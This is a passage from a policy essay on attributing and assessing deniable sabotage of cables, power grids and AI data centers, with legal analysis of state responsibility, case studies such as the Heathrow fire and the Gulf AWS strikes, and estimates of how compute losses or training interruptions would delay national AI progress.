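The Fitburg judges reasoned similarly ten weeks later. Perälä reports that they accepted jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and had consequences in Finland. If higher courts agree, Finland can try foreign crews for deliberate cable damage in its exclusive economic zone, but perhaps not for careless damage. Prosecutors would then have the weakest case against sabotage that looked most like an accident, because they could lose the right to bring the case if they couldn't prove that the crew acted knowingly.

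The Supreme Court may settle whether Finland has jurisdiction. A request for leave to appeal in the Eagle S case was under way by October 29, according to Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026). The defense, which had lost, presumably made the request. If the court agrees to hear the case, its decision could also affect the Fitburg appeal. But even a final ruling for Finland might not lead to an Eagle S trial, because the officers probably would not return, as The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* points out.

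### When a state is responsible for a private crew

If a navy ship cuts a cable, proving who did it also proves that the state is responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the official conduct of a country's armed forces counts as the country's own, even if an officer exceeds orders. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on many of them as statements of existing law.

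The conduct of private people does not normally count as a state's. Article 8 makes an exception if the state instructed them to do it, or directed or controlled them while they did it. A government that paid a merchant captain to damage a particular cable would be responsible, provided someone could prove the arrangement, but merely welcoming the damage would not make it responsible under Article 8.

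The International Court of Justice applied a strict test of control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for all of their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 an appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control," for organized armed groups. The tribunal still generally required specific instructions for private individuals, and a ship's crew looks more like a few individuals than an organized armed group.

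By either standard, Russia would not be responsible for what a particular crew did with an anchor just because it relies on the shadow fleet to export its oil, so Finland would need evidence about that voyage.

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania watched the channel closely, must have known about them and had given no warning. The court let Britain rely more on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where the best evidence would have been.

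The Fitburg case is similar in one way, because Russia controls the waters where the anchor went down. But Finland would still have to show that Russian authorities knew the anchor was down and had a duty to act. A passing ship with its anchor down is also much easier to miss than a minefield.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of the cable breaks in a region are sabotage and the rest are accidents. After one break, investigators find evidence that is 20 times more likely to appear after sabotage than after an accident.

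If sabotage causes 2% of breaks, 1,000 breaks would include 20 cases of sabotage and 980 accidents. Evidence that is 20 times as likely after sabotage as after an accident might appear in all 20 cases of sabotage and 49 of the accidents. Investigators would then find it after 69 breaks, and about 29% of those would be sabotage.

Now suppose there is a 70% chance that a given state ordered any such sabotage. That state would be behind 14 of the 69 breaks, or about 20%. A government that accused it every time this evidence appeared would be wrong about four times out of five.

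The result depends heavily on the starting figure. By the cable industry's worldwide data, 2% is high for an average break, but it may be too low for the Gulf of Finland. With a starting figure of 10%, the same evidence would give a 69% chance of sabotage and a 48% chance that the given state ordered it. Two governments that accept all the same evidence could therefore reach different conclusions about whether an attack was likely.

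Stronger evidence of intent could raise the probability that the given state ordered the break to 70% at most, even if investigators became certain that it was sabotage. Raising the probability to about 95% would take separate evidence, such as a payment, that was eight times as likely if that state had given the order as if it had not.

Analysts can also count the same clue more than once. The Fitburg's Russian port of departure, route and captain are features that often occur together on ordinary voyages, so the second and third add little to the first. An analyst who treated them as three separate clues, each making Russian involvement three times as likely, would multiply the three factors and get 27, which is too high.

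If a saboteur imitates an accident well, the evidence left behind is about as likely after an accident as after sabotage. The factor of 20 then falls to about one, and the estimated chance of sabotage stays near 2% no matter how much of that evidence investigators collect.

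## Power failures: what they do to AI and how they are mistaken for attacks

After a cable break, investigators can look for a ship, but a power failure may have no suspect, because its cause can be damp insulation inside one transformer or the settings of machines across a whole region. In 2025, British officials looked into a possible attack after a substation fire closed Heathrow airport, and Spanish officials did the same after a blackout hit the Iberian Peninsula. Both events turned out to be faults. But people have also attacked power systems, including in North Carolina in 2022 and in Berlin in September 2025 and January 2026.

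### How a data center stays on

Lightning or a broken part can make the voltage on a power line collapse for a few hundredths of a second. Even that can disrupt computers, so data centers have uninterruptible power supplies, which take over the moment the voltage drops. *Incident Review*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the common designs. Most use batteries, which only have to last through a brief disturbance or until a backup generator starts. Others use a heavy spinning flywheel that keeps producing electricity while a diesel engine starts. The pumps and chillers that cool the computers also need protection from voltage drops.

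Battery systems usually return to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers, but flywheel systems typically stay on diesel until someone switches them back. A campus with its own off-grid power plant also needs batteries and spare generating units, because it has no grid to draw on when one of its generators fails.

The fire near Heathrow in March 2025 tested these arrangements. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Britain's National Energy System Operator, three large data centers lost their grid supply and kept running on generators. The local network company asked their operators to stay off the grid, or draw no more than one megawatt, until another transformer was in service. The operators stayed on generators until they were satisfied that the grid could meet their full demand. Heathrow had two other working grid connections, but its plans allowed 10 to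 12 hours to switch the affected systems to them, and the airport closed for most of the day.

The data centers needed backup power for less than a day, so their success is weak evidence that they could get through a week-long outage, when they would depend on fuel deliveries.

### Why training may have less backup

A large diesel generator produces two or three megawatts, so a 1,000-megawatt campus would need several hundred of them, along with fuel and permits. A company needs either that backup or spare chips at another site to serve customers, but it can accept an occasional stop in training because the run can restart from a checkpoint. Some builders have therefore saved money by not providing backup generators or batteries for their training chips where the local grid is reliable. Companies publish little about this, so it is hard to say how common it is.

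Suppose a cluster of 100,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every hour. A sudden stop destroys half an hour of work on average, or 50,000 GPU-hours. If the power stays off for 12 hours, the idle chips lose another 1.2 million GPU-hours, 24 times as much. The two losses together are only about 0.5% of a 100-day run. Restarting adds to the loss because staff have to restore cooling first and then find any equipment that failed in the shutdown.

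A stop of this kind is expensive but causes far less than the six-month delay that Delaney used as a threshold. A power failure could reach that threshold only if it destroyed equipment that takes a very long time to replace.

### Replacing a transformer

Large transformers can take years to replace. They step electricity down from the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level that a town or a data center can use, and the biggest weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers design many of them for a specific place in the grid, do much of the winding by hand and test each one before shipping it. Only a limited number of factories can make them, and orders have grown much faster than production. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, with some large units taking four years.

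These figures are waiting times for a new transformer, and the outage is usually far shorter. The substation that supplied part of Heathrow had three large transformers. One burned and the fire damaged its neighbor, but the third survived. By 12:24 the next afternoon, the local network company had reconnected all but two of its nearly 67,000 affected customers. Grid companies also keep spare transformers and can often reroute power.

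A data center could lose grid power for months if a transformer failed, no spare fitted and no other route had enough capacity. That is more likely for a campus that draws as much power as a city than for an ordinary customer. The owner could install temporary generators, but new gas turbines have long waiting lists.

### When data centers leave the grid together

Switching to backup power protects a data center but can disturb the grid for other customers. A grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use at every moment. If a large amount of demand suddenly disappears, the surplus makes generators spin slightly faster, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause other machines to disconnect, and enough disconnections can lead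 to a blackout. Engineers have long planned for a big power station suddenly failing, but not for losing this much demand at once.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line, and the line's automatic equipment tried several times to restore service. The voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. Data centers using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that the utility had not disconnected any of them. Some had controls that count disturbances and, after several in quick succession, keep the site on backup until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

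Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that the event took place in Northern Virginia and involved 60 data centers. Its headline is more alarming than NERC's findings. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and the voltage at 7% above normal. NERC considered neither a threat to the grid, although operators had to step in to lower the voltage.

A much larger loss followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, reported that a mechanical failure took a power line out of service at 7:56 a.m. Data centers using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%, and operators took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits.

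In August PJM said the grid had suffered no significant reliability impacts. In November, while asking regulators for new rules, it said such events had posed "serious threats." The quick recovery supports the August description, but the largest loss had more than doubled in two years, which is reason for concern. Losing a single site could now come close to the 2024 event. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware at the Anthropic-Amazon campus in Indiana can draw over two thirds of the power those 60 data centers dropped.

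AI can also strain a grid even when nothing has failed. GPUs in a training run work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that AI power swings can "cause physical damage" to grid equipment, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

In 2024, dozens of data centers dropped off the grid within a minute and a half because one part broke and the sites had similar controls. Someone who saw only the disconnections might well have suspected a coordinated attack. Simultaneous failures at many sites are therefore weaker evidence of sabotage than they seem, at least if the sites share a grid. Such failures on separate grids would be much harder to explain.

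### Rules for staying connected

When these events happened, no mandatory NERC standard applied to data centers. NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the losses. In September 2025, it recommended better ways of connecting and operating large loads, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures. In May 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), which listed seven actions. Grid companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

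One of the seven calls for recorders that capture what happens at a data center's connection during a disturbance. The recordings can help investigators tell whether the site reacted to trouble on the line or the trouble began at the site, which is often the first thing they need to know.

On July 16, 2026, six days before the record loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. In its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), FERC said that data centers and similar loads had caused or contributed to multiple disturbances, and that voluntary timelines did not offer enough certainty. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent FERC a proposal in November.

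According to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026), the draft standards cover sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. In May, NERC was considering thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, which would have covered many smaller sites. PJM does not expect this first set of standards to settle the central question of how severe a disturbance a data center must "ride through" without disconnecting from the grid. NERC is likely to address that in 2027.

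Rather than wait, PJM asked FERC on November 16 to approve its own ride-through requirements for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more. Data center owners would have to keep sensitive equipment connected during disturbances that they now avoid by disconnecting. The requirements would start on January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM (2026) already serves about 10 gigawatts of such load and forecasts up to 30 more by 2030. It says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event.

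### How long it took to find the cause

| Event | First official view | Finding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow substation fire, March 2025 | No sign of foul play, but counter-terrorism police led the inquiry | Moisture probably caused a short circuit in a transformer | Five days to drop the criminal inquiry, about 100 to explain the fire |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Grid operator ruled out a cyberattack, but the government and a judge kept the possibility open | Voltage rose and generators disconnected in a cascade | More than eight months for the judge, almost eleven for the engineers |
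| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Deliberate damage | Gunfire at two substations, motive unknown | About a day, but no charges two years later |
| Berlin, September 2025 | Suspected arson | Arson, which self-described anarchists claimed | About a day, but no charges by January |
| Berlin, January 2026 | Suspected arson | Arson, which a far-left group claimed | About a day to establish arson |

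The Heathrow fire began late on a Thursday evening and cut off power to 71,655 customers. On Friday the police said they had no indication of foul play, but counter-terrorism officers were leading the inquiry because the site was so important (Young and M, 2025, *UK police say no indication of foul play in Heathrow fire*). By Tuesday the police no longer considered the fire a potentially criminal matter (BBC, *Heathrow substation fire not suspicious, police say*).

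They could say this long before anyone knew what had started the fire. NESO published the explanation on June 30. Moisture had probably entered a bushing, an insulated connection on the transformer, and the resulting short circuit ignited the oil inside. National Grid, which owned the transformer, had found high moisture there in July 2018. Under its own guidance, such a reading was a sign of an imminent fault and the part should have been replaced. The company did not replace it, and in 2022 it postponed basic maintenance. Ofgem, the energy regulator, then opened its *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc* (2025) to decide whether the company had broken its legal duties.

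An owner in that position would benefit if the public blamed a saboteur. There is no sign that National Grid encouraged people to do so, but governments should remember this incentive when a company reports a suspected attack on badly maintained equipment.

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 left millions of people in Spain and Portugal without electricity for hours. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, quickly ruled out a cyberattack. The next day, according to La Moncloa's *Electricity crisis* (2025), the prime minister said the government had to do its own analysis and was not ruling out any hypothesis, and two state cybersecurity bodies examined the computer records of Red Eléctrica and private operators. A judge, José Luis Calama, opened an inquiry that same day into possible computer sabotage, according to Ara's *The National Court will investigate the blackout* (2025).

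In mid-May the energy minister told parliament there was no evidence of a cyberattack on the grid operator, according to PV Tech's *Spanish Minister rules out cyberattack as reason for April’s blackout* (2025). Judge Calama closed the case the following January, having found no sign of computer terrorism in the technical reports, according to El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025*.

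A panel of 49 European experts published the engineering explanation in March 2026. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that reduced their output or disconnected. Voltage rose quickly and more generators disconnected. This partly resembles the July 2026 event in Virginia, where the first disconnections raised the voltage, which caused further disconnections. In Spain, however, the equipment that disconnected was supplying power, so its loss led to a blackout.

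### Attacks that nobody disguised

In Moore County, someone fired at two substations on a Saturday evening, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for four days. The damage was plainly intentional, and the sheriff soon said so, but the motive was unclear. Investigators announced no evidence of a connection to a local drag show that night, though many people online assumed that the attacker wanted to stop it.

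The Berlin attacks each cut off power to roughly 45,000 to 50,000 customers. Full power returned after about two and a half days in September and after more than four days in January, when the weather was freezing. Letters claiming responsibility appeared within a day of each attack. The September letter named a technology park as the target, and the January letter denounced fossil fuels and the energy demands of AI. Opposition to data centers can therefore motivate attacks on the power supply that leave people with no connection to AI without heating.

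Extremists elsewhere have had similar targets, including in two failed plots in the United States. In 2021 a court sentenced Seth Pendley, a Texan, to ten years in prison for plotting to attack an Amazon data center in Virginia, which he hoped would disable much of the internet. He was almost certainly wrong about the effect, because traffic can move between sites. In 2025 Brandon Russell, the founder of a neo-Nazi group, received 20 years for conspiring to attack substations around Baltimore.

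Extremists like these usually want an audience, so they leave obvious damage or publish a letter. A state that wants deniability would do neither, or would hide behind someone who does. So although police quickly recognized the attacks in Berlin and North Carolina, that is poor evidence that they would recognize a disguised one.

### The first days

In all five cases, officials' first judgment about whether there had been an attack was right. These are only a few famous events, and none involved a saboteur who tried to imitate a fault. Still, they suggest that a government should lean toward treating a failure as a fault if a few days pass without signs of an intruder, traces of tampering or a credible claim of responsibility. It should not wait for a full explanation before calming the public, because a full explanation took between three and eleven months in the two cases that were not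 attacks.

A confrontation with China would probably end before engineers could explain a power failure at a large American data center. Until the engineers had an explanation, officials might know only that nobody had found signs of an attack.

The British response is a useful model. Counter-terrorism police took charge so they could secure evidence if the fire proved to be a crime, but they told the public from the start that they had no reason to think it was. Spain was also sensible to check the grid operator's conclusion independently, since the operator was judging its own system. Neither step would have done much harm if the suspicion was wrong.

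A data center operator may know even less than the government. Two of the three operators near Heathrow told NESO that they got their early updates from the network company's online portal and would have preferred direct contact. Whatever had caused the fire, they first had to keep their generators supplied and stay off the grid until it was stable. After that, an operator's interests can conflict with an investigator's. Repair crews want to clear away burned equipment and restart machines, but this may destroy the parts and computer logs that investigators could use to tell a fault from an attack. Operators can reduce this conflict by copying the logs and photographing and storing damaged parts before repairs begin.

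It also matters who carries out the longer investigation. The chairs of ENTSO-E's panel came from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected, and its members included regulators as well as engineers. Washington would easily accept an American finding that an American data center had failed by accident, but a finding that cleared China after weeks of public suspicion might need a panel as independent as ENTSO-E's. The United States and China have no joint body that could provide that independence.

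## How long damage to data centers sets AI back

Power usually returns within days, and a training run can then restart from a checkpoint. Damage to the data center itself lasts longer. In the clearest case, Iranian drones hit sites in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, in March 2026. Six months later, the company told customers that some of their data was permanently lost.

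*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes an open wartime attack on cloud sites that caused banking, payments, ride sharing and business software services to fail. The attack is not direct evidence about deniable sabotage of a frontier training run, but it does show how physical damage affects a data center and how slowly the owner may recover.

### From one day to more than six months

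The strikes began on Sunday, March 1. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit a data center in the United Arab Emirates, "creating sparks and fire," in a notice quoted by The Stack's *Get your data out now, says AWS on ME-CENTRAL-1*. The fire department shut off both the building's main power and its backup generators. By Monday, a second group of data centers in the country had lost power, and AWS was telling customers to move important data elsewhere.

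Drones directly struck two of Amazon's cloud data centers in the UAE, and another landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reported structural damage, broken power equipment and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires. *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (Tuoi Tre News) reported that Amazon first expected restoration to take at least a day. The company soon changed this estimate to "prolonged."

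Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain a second time in March, and further damage in April took all of its service there offline. On April 30 AWS said that its sites in Bahrain and the UAE could not support customers' applications, and it had stopped billing for them. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery would take up to six months. But according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), on September 15 AWS gave up on all data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

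At least some of Amazon's damaged data centers in the UAE and Bahrain may reopen with new machines. AWS told its UAE customers that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure. The AWS statements concern data and computing resources, but some reports, including Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), described the sites themselves as beyond restarting.

Even in this case, AWS did not confirm the drone strikes until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, by The Stack's count. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, saying it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Without a war going on, reports of "objects" and a fire would have left considerable doubt about the cause on the first day.

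### Why nearby copies were not enough

AWS sells its services by region, and each region has at least three availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centers with their own power supply and network connections. The zones in a region are up to 100 kilometers apart, and dedicated fiber connects them.

The distance between zones is a compromise, because many customers want every change to their data, such as a bank transfer, copied to another zone before it counts as complete. A signal covers 100 kilometers of fiber in about half a millisecond, so waiting for a zone that far away to confirm the copy adds about one millisecond. A backup 5,000 kilometers away would add about 50 milliseconds, which is too slow for some systems that make thousands of changes in sequence.

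Zones that close together can survive a fire or a local flood, because such an event will rarely reach two of them. AWS designs for power cuts, water disruption, severed fiber, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The list does not include war, in which a military can hit places 60 kilometers apart within hours.

Two of the three UAE zones failed together. Other data centers normally take over when one stops, but Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that losing several can leave too little capacity for all the work. Customers were responsible for any backups outside the region, and some had none because the law required banks, hospitals or public agencies to keep their data inside the country. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) calls this problem "lose-lose."

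The victims Christian names are all in the Gulf, including three large banks in the Emirates and the ride-hailing service Careem. Chan's description of the damage as localized and limited fits the evidence better than Christian's claim of global disruption. Most customers had restored their operations in other regions by September.

An AI developer can fairly easily avoid the worst of what happened in Bahrain by regularly sending its checkpoints to another continent. If it then lost the cluster, it would keep nearly all the work but need another cluster to continue.

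Rebuilding times elsewhere are hard to infer from the Gulf, where fighting continued and AWS's sites were damaged more than once. An owner in a country at peace should be able to rebuild faster, but a frontier cluster needs far more power equipment than an ordinary cloud site, and its chips are in short supply. More than six months is plausible for a badly damaged site, though one case in a war zone is weak evidence for that estimate.

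### The arithmetic of a growing total

A country's loss is different because the country keeps adding new chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total computing power in use will also double about every nine months.

Suppose a country plans to double its compute every nine months, and it loses 90 of its 100 units. If it still adds as many units as it had planned, it has 110 units after nine months instead of 200. Without the loss, it would have reached 110 after little more than a month, so it is about eight months behind. After 18 months it has 310 units instead of 400 and is about three months behind. Under the same assumptions, a country that loses a fraction *f* of its compute is behind by 9 × log₂[1 / (1 − *f* × 2^(−*t*/9))] months after *t*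 months.

| Share of compute lost | Months behind at once | After 9 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 30 | 7.8 | 3.3 |

The loss stays at 90 units while the country's total compute grows, so even a country that had lost nine tenths of its compute would see its setback fall below Delaney's six-month threshold within a year.

The table shows how many chips a country has, but research also depends on the work the lost chips would have done in the meantime. If the country's compute had always grown at this pace, its total computing to date would lag by at most about five months, and the lag would peak a little over a year after the loss.

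These figures exclude any rebuilding beyond what was already planned, so they may overstate the delay. They also treat all chips as interchangeable, which makes the delay look shorter, because a frontier training run needs a very large cluster. A company that lost its only such cluster might have to rent from a competitor or wait for its next campus, which could set it back by many months even if the national total hardly changed.

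Chip supply makes a much larger difference, because compute is growing so fast that most of the chips that will be in use in two years have not been made yet. A country that received no new chips for a year would end the year 12 months behind, even if none of its data centers were damaged. A country that had lost 90% of its chips but kept its supply would by then be less than six months behind.

If a country suffered both losses, how far behind it fell would depend on how production recovered. If deliveries resumed at the level originally planned for that date, the country would be about six months behind two years after the damage, compared with two months if supply had never stopped. If deliveries resumed at the level where they had stopped, it would stay at least a year behind for as long as the trend lasted. The second case seems closer to what happens when factories must be rebuilt,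 because new production lines take time to reach full output.

### A simulation of larger losses

A researcher whom Delaney mentored has built a more elaborate model of the same problem. Unlike the arithmetic above, it accounts for better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same chips. The model therefore uses "effective compute," the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the calculations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles.

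The researcher first set the level of effective compute a developer would need to reach superintelligence. The researcher then forecast compute in the United States and China, based partly on Epoch AI's data, and estimated how extra compute speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Finally, the researcher removed some of the compute and measured how much later each country reached the target. The runs differed in the share of compute lost, whether chip production was also disrupted, and whether the damage happened once or continued.

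Losing between 50% and 90% of its compute once delayed a country's AI progress very little if its chip supply survived. When chip production was damaged and the data centers survived, the greatest delay was nearly ten times as long, but only if the damage happened early. By the time a country had models powerful enough to frighten a rival, it had already installed most of the chips it needed. Damaging both did not make the greatest delay much longer, although the effect faded more slowly. Much longer delays required destroying 90% of each month's new compute as it arrived, indefinitely.

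The researcher estimates that extensive attacks would delay AI by roughly one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. Both the simulation and the simple arithmetic suggest that a growing country would recover from data center damage alone within months, so even the low end of the one-to-five-year range is too long for that case.

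The simulation makes the strong assumption that the country under attack keeps racing and pays whatever it takes to stay on its building schedule. If a foreign power began destroying data centers, private investors might stop financing them and insurers might stop covering them. The government would then have to pay or accept a longer delay. The simulation also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research. If that effect is weak, algorithms would account for less of the loss. The simulation covers only compute, so it does not estimate the effect of a project losing its leading researchers or its secrets.

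### Pooling what survives

A government could also take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading developer. The researcher assumed that this developer would receive nine tenths of the country's remaining compute and of all later additions, and would use it only for research. Under that assumption, the takeover nearly canceled the delay from a single attack on both data centers and chip production. In some of the milder cases, the leading developer ended up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

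A hypothetical example shows how that is possible. Suppose the leading developer owns 20% of a country's compute and uses 60% of it for research, so its research gets 12% of the national total. The country then loses 90% of its compute. If the government gives 90% of what remains to the developer's research, that research has 9% of the original national total. The project that the attacker wanted to stop has lost only a quarter of its compute.

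Combining other companies' computing into a single program would be difficult. The companies would resist, their customers would lose services they rely on, and code written for one kind of chip may need months of work before it runs well on another. But after a major attack on its territory, a government could probably override the companies. An attack meant to slow a dispersed commercial industry might therefore cause a single state program to replace it.

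### Scale against deniability

A single ruined data center can look like an accident, but losing one hardly affects a large country's total compute. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74%. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks average about half a percent of the world total each. By the same formula as before, losing an average site would put American compute about three days behind.

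The simulation's author expects that delaying AI by several years would involve several dozen targets, assuming compute becomes more concentrated in huge clusters. Today's figures suggest a higher number. Nine tenths of American compute is about two thirds of the world total, but all 86 tracked sites, some of them in China, hold only 44% of that total.

No one would mistake damage on that scale for bad luck. If each of 86 large data centers had a hypothetical 1% chance of burning down by accident in any year, one such fire would be expected about every 14 months, but three in the same month would happen by chance only about once in 17,000 months.

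Accidents are not always independent, as the mass disconnections in Virginia showed. A faulty batch of batteries, for example, could cause several fires. But the Virginia sites were undamaged, and investigators can check destroyed sites for a shared component. If they found none after a dozen fires, they would be sure of sabotage long before they had worked out the details of any single fire. They would also have few suspects, since very few states could destroy that many data centers.

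Spreading the damage over several years would make it less conspicuous, but growth in compute would limit the delay. If the United States lost 5% of its compute every three months, the delay would level off at about two and a half months, well short of Delaney's six. At current totals, each loss would equal about seven average data centers. That is more than two dozen a year, which would still be an obvious campaign.

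Any damage that a state could deny would therefore do very little to hold back a rival's whole AI industry. It is also obvious who is responsible for measures that cut off chip supply without destroying anything, such as export controls or a blockade. This removes much of the middle of MAIM's escalation ladder, at least for physical damage. Neither the simulation nor these figures cover sabotage of the software in a training run.

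China would have to damage many more sites than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home. An attack on the supply of American-designed chips would also hurt Chinese developers, who still use many of them. For these reasons, the simulation's author considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible.

### When a short delay could still matter

A delay of a few months would matter more if the race were close. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If the United States lost 90% of its compute, nine months later it would be roughly seven months behind where it would otherwise have been.

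A delay in compute probably causes a shorter delay in models, though. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If compute doubles every nine months, it takes 30 months to grow tenfold. By that rough conversion, each month of lost growth in compute shortens the lead by 0.4 to 0.8 months, and the eight-month lag shortens it by about three to six months. The United States would then still be slightly ahead. It would be much more vulnerable in the first weeks, when it had only a tenth of its former compute. If the decisive research happened then, the later recovery might come too late.

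An intelligence recursion could be such a period. If two projects were only weeks apart, a delay of weeks could change which came first. But the saboteur would have to know how close they were, and Arnold's argument that governments cannot measure this reliably is strongest when the gap is this small.

A follower might also gain less than it hoped by slowing the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how long agreements to restrain AI could hold, a lead gives time to respond because the follower has to catch up first. A follower catches up faster if it relies little on diffusion, the spread of advances from the leader. Mueller's "fast follower" relies heavily on diffusion, so it would gain least from slowing the leader.

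A government might also want delay to gain time for safety research or for negotiating limits on AI. The simulation's author doubts that time gained by force would help much with either, because the victim would probably move its work into protected military facilities, concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker, and have less reason to believe the attacker's promises. This objection is persuasive for missile strikes. It is weaker for an unexplained fire at one site, but such a fire would gain very little time.

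A brief, deniable outage would be most useful for interrupting a military's use of AI models, rather than for slowing training. American forces use AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, and the military did not disclose whether the Gulf strikes affected its systems. If officers come to rely on AI models for planning or intelligence, losing access for two days at the start of a crisis could matter more than losing two months of research. The military could guard against this by keeping copies of the model at distant sites with chips in reserve. Banks in the Gulf turned out to need the same kind of backup.

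## Whether training across many sites removes the weak point

A bank or a military can guard against losing a data center by keeping a second copy of a finished model far away. A training run is harder to protect because its chips have to keep exchanging results. A single fire can end the run if all the chips are on one campus. Splitting them evenly across ten campuses limits the loss to a tenth of the chips, but the other nine campuses may still have to stop.

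*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls a run "distributed" if one organization coordinates it across distant sites. In decentralized training, many independent owners pool their chips, often over the internet. A large AI company that wanted to protect a frontier run would choose distributed training.

### Why one failure stops a run

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. In each step, each group of chips computes a change to the parameters, called a gradient. All the groups then apply the average of these changes, which keeps every copy of the model identical. If a chip fails during a step, the average is incomplete and the other chips cannot start the next step. Someone has to remove or replace the failed chip, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost work.

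Training on a large cluster is interrupted several times a day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training an earlier generation of its models, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, one every 186 minutes. About 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovering from such failures, puts the cluster's size at 16,000 GPUs. That works out to one interruption per GPU every 5.7 years, but all 16,000 have to work at once. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

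One deliberate stop would hardly stand out among eight accidental ones a day. It would also do very little harm if the company had a recent checkpoint.

### How often to save

Engineers who save too often waste time saving, and those who save too rarely lose more work when something breaks. Suppose training pauses for *s* minutes during each save and the cluster fails every *F* minutes on average. If engineers save every *T* minutes, the share of time they lose is about

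*s*/*T* + *T*/(2*F*)

Here *s*/*T* is the time spent saving, and *T*/(2*F*) is the work lost to failures, which come on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, so the best interval is

*T* = √(2*sF*)

If each save takes one minute and failures are 186 minutes apart, engineers should save about every 19 minutes, and they lose about 10% of their time. Saving once an hour would raise the loss to about 18%. The formula leaves out restart time, which does not depend on how often they save.

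Brief stops therefore delay training very little, even in large numbers. About eight extra stops a day would double the failure rate of the Llama 3 run and raise the share of training time lost from about 10% to 15%. A 100-day run would finish about five days late.

Growth in cluster size is a bigger problem. A cluster with ten times as many equally reliable chips would fail ten times as often, or about every 19 minutes. If each save took a minute, the share of computing time lost would rise to about a third. Cutting the save to ten seconds would reduce the loss to about 13%. So AI companies have a strong commercial reason to make their training runs survive failures, whether or not they worry about sabotage.

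Checkpoints help less if nobody notices the damage. Meta's list of causes includes silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong numbers and keeps running. If engineers discovered the corruption a week later, they might have to go back to a week-old checkpoint.

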